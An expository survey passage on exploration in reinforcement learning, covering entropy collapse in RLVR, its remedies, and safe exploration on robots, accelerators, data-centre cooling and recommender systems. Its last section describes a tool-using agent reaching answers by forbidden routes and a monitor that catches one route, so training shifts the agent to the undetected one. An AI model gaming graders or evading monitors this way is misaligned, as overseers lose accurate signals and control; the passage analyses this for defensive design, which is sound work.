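Newer evidence is mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 checkpoints on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They nevertheless conclude that the model only got better at choosing among what it already knew, partly because its internal signals for reasoning mistakes became no clearer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable in early checkpoints and clear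 by the end, and describes them as new. Neither study settles the matter, because the first tested a small model that improved by only about three points, and the features in the second may have existed from the start but been too weak to detect.

#### What pass@k measures

Pass@k measures whether a model will find a right answer given repeated attempts and a reliable checker. This is useful in programming, where a system can generate 100 solutions and run the tests on each. But pass@k is a poor measure of reasoning when guesses can succeed. For example, if every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time.

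When Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right if any of its boxed results was correct, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the apparent gain from RLVR can therefore come from learning where to put the answer.

Pass@k cannot prove that a solution is entirely new, because a softmax policy gives every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle write any solution. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps and the model takes each with probability 10%. It then succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. Training that raises each probability to 90% brings the success rate to 35%. For a user this is a new ability, even though it can also be described as making an existing solution more likely.

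### Remedies

#### Room for rare tokens to grow

GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch of answers. To keep them small, it stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20% higher than when the model wrote the answer. A token's probability can then rise from 1% to only about 1.2% in one batch, and needs at least 22 batches to reach 50%. Asymmetric clipping, or "clip-higher", raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%, which cuts the minimum to 16 batches. Xu and colleagues found that most of the updates blocked by the upper limit would have raised entropy.

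A higher limit also lets the probabilities of common tokens grow further. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR* therefore sets wider limits for rare tokens and narrower ones for common tokens, and changes them during training. One schedule first raises entropy and later lowers it. The paper reports less entropy collapse and better benchmark results.

#### Controlling entropy directly

An entropy bonus acts on all tokens alike. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, restrain updates only on the few tokens that contribute most to the drop in entropy. OPEFO, from Xu and colleagues, rescales the updates that lower entropy and those that raise it so that they cancel. For example, if the entropy-lowering updates total 3 and the entropy-raising updates total 1, OPEFO multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so that both total 1.5.

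Xu and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems:

| Method | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

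Two thirds of OPEFO's advantage over ordinary GRPO came from updating once per batch, which by itself did nothing to prevent collapse. Clip-higher improved accuracy but not pass@32. The entropy bonus made entropy grow out of control after about 400 steps, and the answers became long and rambling.

These rankings are tentative. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks used to rank the methods, which can inflate results. They also report a higher pass@8 than pass@16 for the entropy bonus on AIME 2024, even though extra attempts can't reduce the chance of success.

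Clip-Cov also failed in one run by Yu and colleagues, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers ran up to the length limit, and almost none contained a final result. Nearly every group then contained only wrong answers, so the model had no signal from which to recover.

#### Rewarding variety and coverage

Developers can also reward the model for unusual answers, although *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* found at best a modest benefit from such bonuses.

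Another approach is to optimise pass@k itself. Raising a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 8, this factor is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% and 0.06 at 50%, so training concentrates on hard problems. Chen and colleagues use a version of this weighting that allows for uncertainty about p, called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). They compared it with simply stopping earlier. All the trained models in this table used a method that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones:

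| Training | OlympiadBench: pass@1 / pass@256 | MinervaMath: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| 5 epochs | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| BBG | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 without losing coverage, but it hardly expanded coverage on these benchmarks. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Its method protects the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely, and most of its advantage came from preserving that ability. Stopping after 5 epochs adds no overhead and achieved much of the same benefit.

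#### Going back after a collapse

Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint when exploration collapses. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web and examining images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. Their rule detects a collapse only if entropy falls sharply and the reward stops rising. It then restores a checkpoint from before the collapse, strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate.

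A new run from the step 20 checkpoint did better in validation than the original run. At step 25 it scored 42.3%. However, this was a single run that changed both the bonus and the learning rate, so it is unclear which change helped. The 42.3% also depends on allowing 75 rounds of tool calls at test time. With 50 rounds, the score was 35.7%.

Rollback makes sense when each step is slow, as it was here: generating the answers for one step took 25 minutes on average after the first five steps. But it can't restore solutions the model had already lost when the checkpoint was saved.

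### Why low entropy doesn't prove a bad local optimum

A model that has learned the right answer should have low entropy. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, split evenly between two methods, and the rest are spread evenly over eight mistakes. The entropy over these ten outcomes is 2.08. If training removes all the mistakes and keeps both methods, entropy falls to 0.69 and the model loses nothing useful. If training instead removes one method and leaves the mistake rate unchanged, entropy falls only to 1.73, even though the model has lost a correct method.

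Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones for every model and method they compared. Entropy can therefore fall partly because a model makes fewer mistakes.

In the same study, methods with low entropy differed in how well they preserved pass@64. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its first-attempt accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was still 61.0% with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger one, only slightly below GRPO's. But its pass@64 fell 7.2 and 5.2 points below the base models' scores, the largest drops in the study. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov also ended with very low entropy, yet it had the best MATH-500 accuracy of any method, and its pass@64 was slightly above the base model's. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

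A model can have high entropy without exploring usefully. Aphale and Liu tried to fix the model they had trained most heavily on imitation by using label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token some probability. First-attempt success before GRPO rose to 60.0%, but peak success within ten attempts during GRPO was only 21.4%, the lowest in the study. Label smoothing had spread the added probability evenly across all tokens, including useless ones.

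To show that a model is stuck at a bad local optimum, researchers need evidence that a better policy exists. This could be problems that the model used to solve, or a run from an earlier checkpoint that reaches a higher reward under the same test conditions.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The model then maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. In theory, the best policy gives each complete answer y a probability proportional to

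$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the rule that keeps Safe-Support Q-Learning close to its trusted policy. With β = 0.1, the penalty allows the odds of a right answer to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A success rate of 5% can rise to 99.9%, but a rate of one in a million can rise only to about 2%. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and even a 5% rate can rise only to 28%. The penalty therefore limits improvement most on solutions the model hardly ever found at the start.

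The same formula also preserves variety, because it multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same amount. In the equation example, the model initially factored five times as often as it completed the square. With β = 0.1, the best policy almost never makes a mistake and still uses the two methods in a 5 to 1 ratio. Without the penalty, the ratio had grown to more than 30 to 1 by the time only 1% of attempts were wrong.

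Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty also protects behavior that the checking program ignores, such as writing clearly, because it pulls the model towards text the starting model would write. But if the starting model already gives a narrow range of answers, the penalty preserves that too.

These calculations describe the best policy under the penalty, which a real training run may not reach. In the one direct test among these studies, Aphale and Liu added a penalty with β = 0.01. Peak success within ten attempts fell from 82.4% to 68.4% for the model with one epoch of imitation, and from 52.7% to 46.1% for the one with 5.8 epochs. They used one random seed and tried only one value of β, so a different strength might work better.

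## How is exploration kept safe in real systems?

On real machines, an agent rarely explores freely. Engineers choose which settings it may change, limit how far and how fast it may do so, and often keep a separate system that can stop the machine. Teams that tune robots and particle accelerators start from algorithms with safety proofs, though the version they run usually differs from the one proved safe. The best-documented experiment on data-centre cooling relied on fixed limits instead.

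### Tuning a drone and a walking robot

A robot's controller turns measurements into motor commands using a few numbers, called gains, which engineers normally adjust by hand. Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, automates this by using a probabilistic model of earlier results to choose each trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers on tuning real hardware this way and traces the first such experiment, on a walking robot, to 2007.

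Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre. Its controller set the tilt by the rule

$$u = k_1\,(x - r) + k_2\,\dot{x}$$

where x is the drone's position, r the target and ẋ the speed. SafeOpt could change only k₁ and k₂. It started from one pair of gains that kept the drone stable but flew badly, and it could choose from a grid of 10,000 pairs. The researchers deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. According to them, an ordinary optimistic method would have started with one of these, because its model was most uncertain there. SafeOpt tested three pairs close to the starting point, then spread out, and finally concentrated on the best area. None of its 30 tests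 fell below the safety threshold, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

The proof doesn't fully cover this experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant and used intervals of two standard deviations, a rule of thumb that later failed in many of Fiedler and colleagues' simulations. They also defined safety as a minimum performance score. This is a reasonable substitute for stability because an unstable drone scores badly, but a drone could still meet the threshold while passing close to a person. The paper describes no fallback for a flight that goes wrong. The 30 trials without a failure are weak evidence of safety because, even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% at 95% confidence.

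In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) tuned a four-legged robot's controller with GoSafeOpt, which can switch to a backup controller during a run. Motors in the same position on each leg shared their gains, so the robot's twelve motors required tuning only six numbers. The safety limit capped the robot's deviation from its planned movement at every moment of a run.

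The robot first learned to trot and then to crawl. The best gains for trotting worked much worse for crawling, so the researchers treated the gait as a context, which let the algorithm use what it had learned from one gait to tune the other. The algorithm needed 50 tests per gait and never exceeded the limit in three repetitions of the experiment. In simulation, an optimistic method without a safety rule exceeded the limit in 4.7% of trotting tests and 8% of crawling tests. GoSafeOpt found trotting gains that were nearly as good without exceeding it.

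Widmer and colleagues acknowledge the common problem that engineers rarely know the constants the proof depends on. They add that a wrong setting in the rule that triggers the backup can make the search for distant safe regions dangerous or prevent it.

### Tuning particle accelerators

A particle accelerator has hundreds of settings that its operators have to readjust often. They see the effect of a change within seconds, but a bad setting can send part of the beam into the equipment. SafeOpt can't search this many settings directly. The drone's grid had 100 values for each gain, and a grid that fine for 16 settings would have 10³² combinations.

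*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) introduced LineBO, which searches along one line at a time. It picks a direction through the best setting so far, explores safely along that line, and then picks a new direction from the best point it found. Searching only along lines can create a new local optimum. If the safe region is U-shaped, with the search at one tip and the best setting at the other, SafeOpt can explore around the bend, but a straight line between the tips leaves the safe region.

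Researchers tested LineBO on SwissFEL, a Swiss machine that produces X-ray pulses. After 600 steps, which took about 15 minutes, the safe version of the algorithm had found a setting with more pulse energy than the experts' previous setting. But the monitors that detect stray electrons were unavailable, so the main limit was a minimum pulse energy. The test showed that the algorithm could respect a limit, but did not establish whether it could protect the machine.

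Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, ran a more demanding test on HIPA, a proton accelerator at the same institute. The aim was to reduce the amount of stray beam by adjusting up to 16 magnets. The algorithm had to keep 224 signals, mostly currents and temperatures, below their limits. It rescaled each one to

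$$g = \frac{\text{signal} - \text{limit}}{\text{limit}}$$

so that g = 0 means the signal is at its limit. In its recommended form, the algorithm tries a setting only if the upper end of every signal's confidence interval is at most −0.1, which is 90% of the limit. It also moves by no more than a tenth of the allowed range at a time.

HIPA has a separate protection system, the interlock, which stops the beam when a signal gets too high. Where a signal also had a lower warning limit, the researchers gave the algorithm that limit instead, so that a small overshoot would not stop the machine. They also ran the first tests at about 5% of the normal beam current. CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead in the table are standard search methods without a safety rule.

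| Method | Low current, 5 magnets | Full current, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LineBO, small steps, directions estimated from data | No shutdown | No shutdown in two runs |
| Safe LineBO, small steps, one magnet at a time | No shutdown | Shutdown after 110 steps |
| LineBO without the safety rule | Shutdown at step 19 | – |
| CMA-ES | Over a warning limit, no shutdown | Shutdown after 50 steps |
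| Nelder–Mead | Shutdown at step 12 | – |

One of the safe versions also stopped the machine. For the tests at full current, Kirschner and colleagues had used an earlier configuration with no safety margin, and had combined all 224 signals into one by taking the highest. This combined signal can change direction abruptly when one signal overtakes another, which makes it hard for a Gaussian process to predict. The researchers suspect that this made the intervals wrong, or that noise pushed a signal over its limit. Modelling the signals separately also has a drawback, because small risks add up. If each of 224 independent predictions has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 20%.

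The interlock limits the damage, but restarting the machine takes time. The algorithm also learns little from a shutdown, because the beam stops before the system records the measurement. Operators can also watch plots of the region the algorithm considers safe and make its settings more cautious if the region looks too large.

Other accelerators use similar limits. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a tool for the SuperKEKB accelerator that keeps the background caused by injecting new particles below a threshold, so the search doesn't trigger an emergency stop.

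These tools search for one good setting, whereas reinforcement learning in the fuller sense trains a policy that keeps reacting as conditions change. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, finds that some such policies already run on real accelerators and are especially useful when a decision is needed too quickly to run a new search. He still counts safety among the open problems. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) observes that most of the deep reinforcement learning systems it discusses have not yet been deployed long-term.

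### When caution slowed the search

Caution sometimes made tuning faster. At HIPA, a search without the step limit took about 1.5 times as long, because the machine's stabilising systems needed more time to settle after a large change. The step limit didn't make the final result worse. At SwissFEL, the researchers found that requiring a minimum pulse energy sped up the search by ruling out many bad settings.

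These results may depend on a good starting point. At full current, HIPA was already close to its best setting, so small steps were enough. Kirschner and colleagues warn that on other machines, a step limit can keep the algorithm at a local optimum. They suggest starting from several points or removing the limit during the line search.

*Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) points out that SafeOpt can also be slow because it tends to explore the whole safe region, including parts that have little to do with the best setting. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports that safe methods that tune more than ten parameters may fail to expand the safe region because the points on their grid are too far apart. Some methods therefore allow a limited number of safety violations to speed up the search. This makes sense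 for a drone above a soft mat, but not for an accelerator that could damage itself.

Nobody yet knows how much caution hinders optimization in general. Stenger and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark problems for control, so each team measures progress on its own machine. Measuring the effect of caution directly also requires running an unsafe method on the same machine. The interlock made that acceptable at HIPA, but it would be hard to justify on a robot that might break.

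### Cooling a data centre

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) let an agent control the cooling of a server floor in a large data centre. The agent set the fan speed and water valve of several dozen cooling units every 30 seconds. It had to keep temperature and air pressure close to their targets while using as little power and water as possible.

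The agent started with almost no knowledge of what its controls did, so it explored for three hours. At each step it changed every control by a small random amount:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u_t + v_t)\bigr), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Past records determined the range from u_min to u_max, and the step limit Δ protected the hardware from wear. If a fan may run at 40% to 80% of its top speed and change by at most 2 percentage points per step, it needs at least 20 steps, or ten minutes, to cross the range. This gives the operators time to notice a problem.

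These limits apply to the controls, not to the temperature, so they don't guarantee that the servers stay cool. A fan speed that is normal for one unit could be dangerous if all its neighbours slowed down too. Independent random changes make this unlikely. If each unit spends a tenth of its time in the lowest tenth of its range, ten neighbouring units are all there at once one ten-billionth of the time. The paper doesn't describe what would take over if the temperature rose too far, though the existing controllers would be an obvious fallback.

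After exploring, the agent fitted a linear model to the data. It then used the model to plan several steps ahead, carried out the first step, and made a new plan 30 seconds later. To find out whether the exploration had been worthwhile, Lazic and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to two other data sets and ran each version for about a day:

| Data behind the model | Amount | Average cost of power and water |
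|---|---|---|
| Random exploration within limits | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Logs of the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Greedy control within limits | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The model from greedy control cost 27% more to run than the one from random exploration. The costs are in arbitrary units and cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Conditions differed between the test days, but the model from random exploration also had the lowest cost in each of the four combinations of water temperature and server load compared.

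The week of logs contained 56 times as much data, but the existing controllers had kept conditions too steady for the data to be informative. They kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. When the servers produced more heat, a controller opened the valve further and the air temperature hardly changed. A model trained on these logs can therefore predict that opening the valve has no effect.

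The agent reduced the average cost from 142.2 to 116.7 compared with the existing controllers when both followed the same temperature rule. But when the water was cool and the servers were less busy, the agent's cost was 12% higher. In money, it saved 6%, or about 9% when it directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers. Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would require longer experiments.

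Later reports describe similar savings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a DeepMind system that picks new cooling settings every five minutes, subject to safety constraints. In live experiments at two facilities, it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. The review also describes a system by the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, with models trained on one to two years of operating data. If the settings hardly changed during that time, the data would have the same weakness as Google's week of logs.

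*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports savings in the low double digits over manually configured cooling, but concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. The savings don't show how often a fallback or a human operator had to step in, which we would need to know to judge safety.

### Releasing a new policy online

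A website's logs can be as uninformative as the cooling logs if the current policy always recommends the same product to the same kind of visitor. A service can fix this by recommending products at random to a small share of its visitors. Suppose it has 10 million visits a day and random recommendations get 20% fewer clicks. Recommending at random in 1% of visits reduces total clicks by only 0.2% and provides 100,000 informative trials a day.

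#### Testing on old data

With some randomness in the logs, the service can estimate how a new policy π would have done before any visitor sees it. For n visits, the standard estimate, which gives rare choices more weight, is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

where x_i describes the visitor, a_i is the product shown, r_i is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability with which the old policy chose that product.

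Suppose half of 10,000 visitors are regulars, and the old policy shows product A to 90% of regulars but only 10% of newcomers. Everyone else sees product B:

| Visitors | Product | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | A | 4,500 | 450 |
| Regulars | B | 500 | 60 |
| Newcomers | A | 500 | 10 |
| Newcomers | B | 4,500 | 135 |

B does better than A with both groups, but A has a higher overall click rate (9.2% versus 3.9%) because the policy mostly shows it to regulars, who click more. The formula corrects for this. It estimates a click rate of (60/0.1 + 135/0.9)/10,000 = 7.5% for a policy that always shows B, and 6% for one that always shows A.

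If the old policy had shown only A to regulars, p_i for B would be zero and the logs would contain no regulars who saw B. Regulars' click rate on B could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the value of always showing B could be anywhere from 1.5% to 51.5%. More data from the same policy wouldn't narrow this range.

An action that the old policy takes very rarely is almost as hard to evaluate as one it never takes. With a million visits and a click rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimated click rate is about 0.07 percentage points for a product that the old policy shows 10% of the time, and 0.7 points for one it shows 0.1% of the time. The problem gets worse with long sequences of decisions. If the old policy makes the same choice as the new one with probability 50% at each of ten steps, only one session in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step.

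#### Starting small and going back

Old data can't show how people will react to something new, so a service can release a new policy in stages, for example to 1% of visitors, then 10%, then everyone. If a warning signal such as the number of complaints gets too high, the service automatically restores the previous policy.

A small first stage limits the damage, but it can miss rare harms. If 100,000 visits pass without a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 cases a day at full scale. Some problems also arise only at full scale, such as when a policy sends everyone to the same shop and it sells out. Rolling back a policy also can't reverse purchases already made or messages already sent.

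A rollback rule that is too strict can also keep the service at a local optimum. Suppose a new layout loses 3% of clicks in the first week, while people get used to it, and gains 5% afterwards. A rule that restores the old layout whenever clicks fall by 2% will remove the new one before the gain appears. The conservative bandit rule of Wu and colleagues can allow a temporary drop because it limits the total loss since the start. With a limit of 10%, the new layout could continue through the first week once the data showed that it was losing only about 3%.

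### Language model agents that use tools

A language model agent can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. During training, it explores by trying different commands and receives a reward if it completes the task. These commands run on real software, so if the training environment is connected to the internet, exploration can affect other people's systems.

SafeOpt's approach is hard to transfer to this setting because similar commands can have very different effects. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a single character from one that deletes everything on the disk. Developers can instead use ordinary computer security tools, such as running the agent in an isolated environment (a sandbox), allowing connections only to listed network addresses, and giving it passwords that work only for its task. If something goes wrong, they can stop the run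 and restore a saved copy of the environment. As with a website's rollback, this doesn't undo effects outside the environment.

Rare mistakes matter more in training than in a single run, because training can reinforce them. Suppose the agent leaves its permitted scope in one episode in 100,000, for instance by opening a file that contains the answers. A million training episodes would include about ten of these violations. If the grader checks only the final answer, each one may earn the full reward. When such an episode is the only success in its group, GRPO gives it a large advantage, which makes the agent more likely to repeat the behavior.

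A penalty for violations helps only if something detects them. Suppose the agent has two forbidden ways to reach the answers, and a monitor always catches the first but never the second. Training with a penalty then removes the first and reinforces the second, while the number of alarms falls to zero. A sandbox that blocks both doesn't have this weakness, as long as it has no gaps.

Strict limits also restrict what the agent can learn. An agent that trains without network access never practises using the network, just as an agent with Safe-Support Q-Learning never learns to take an action that its trusted policy avoids. A developer can allow risky commands but require a person to approve each one. If 2% of 1,000 commands need approval and each approval takes five minutes, the agent waits 100 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for one important task but not for millions of training episodes.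 A realistic copy of the outside system is more practical for training because the agent can practise on it without affecting anyone.
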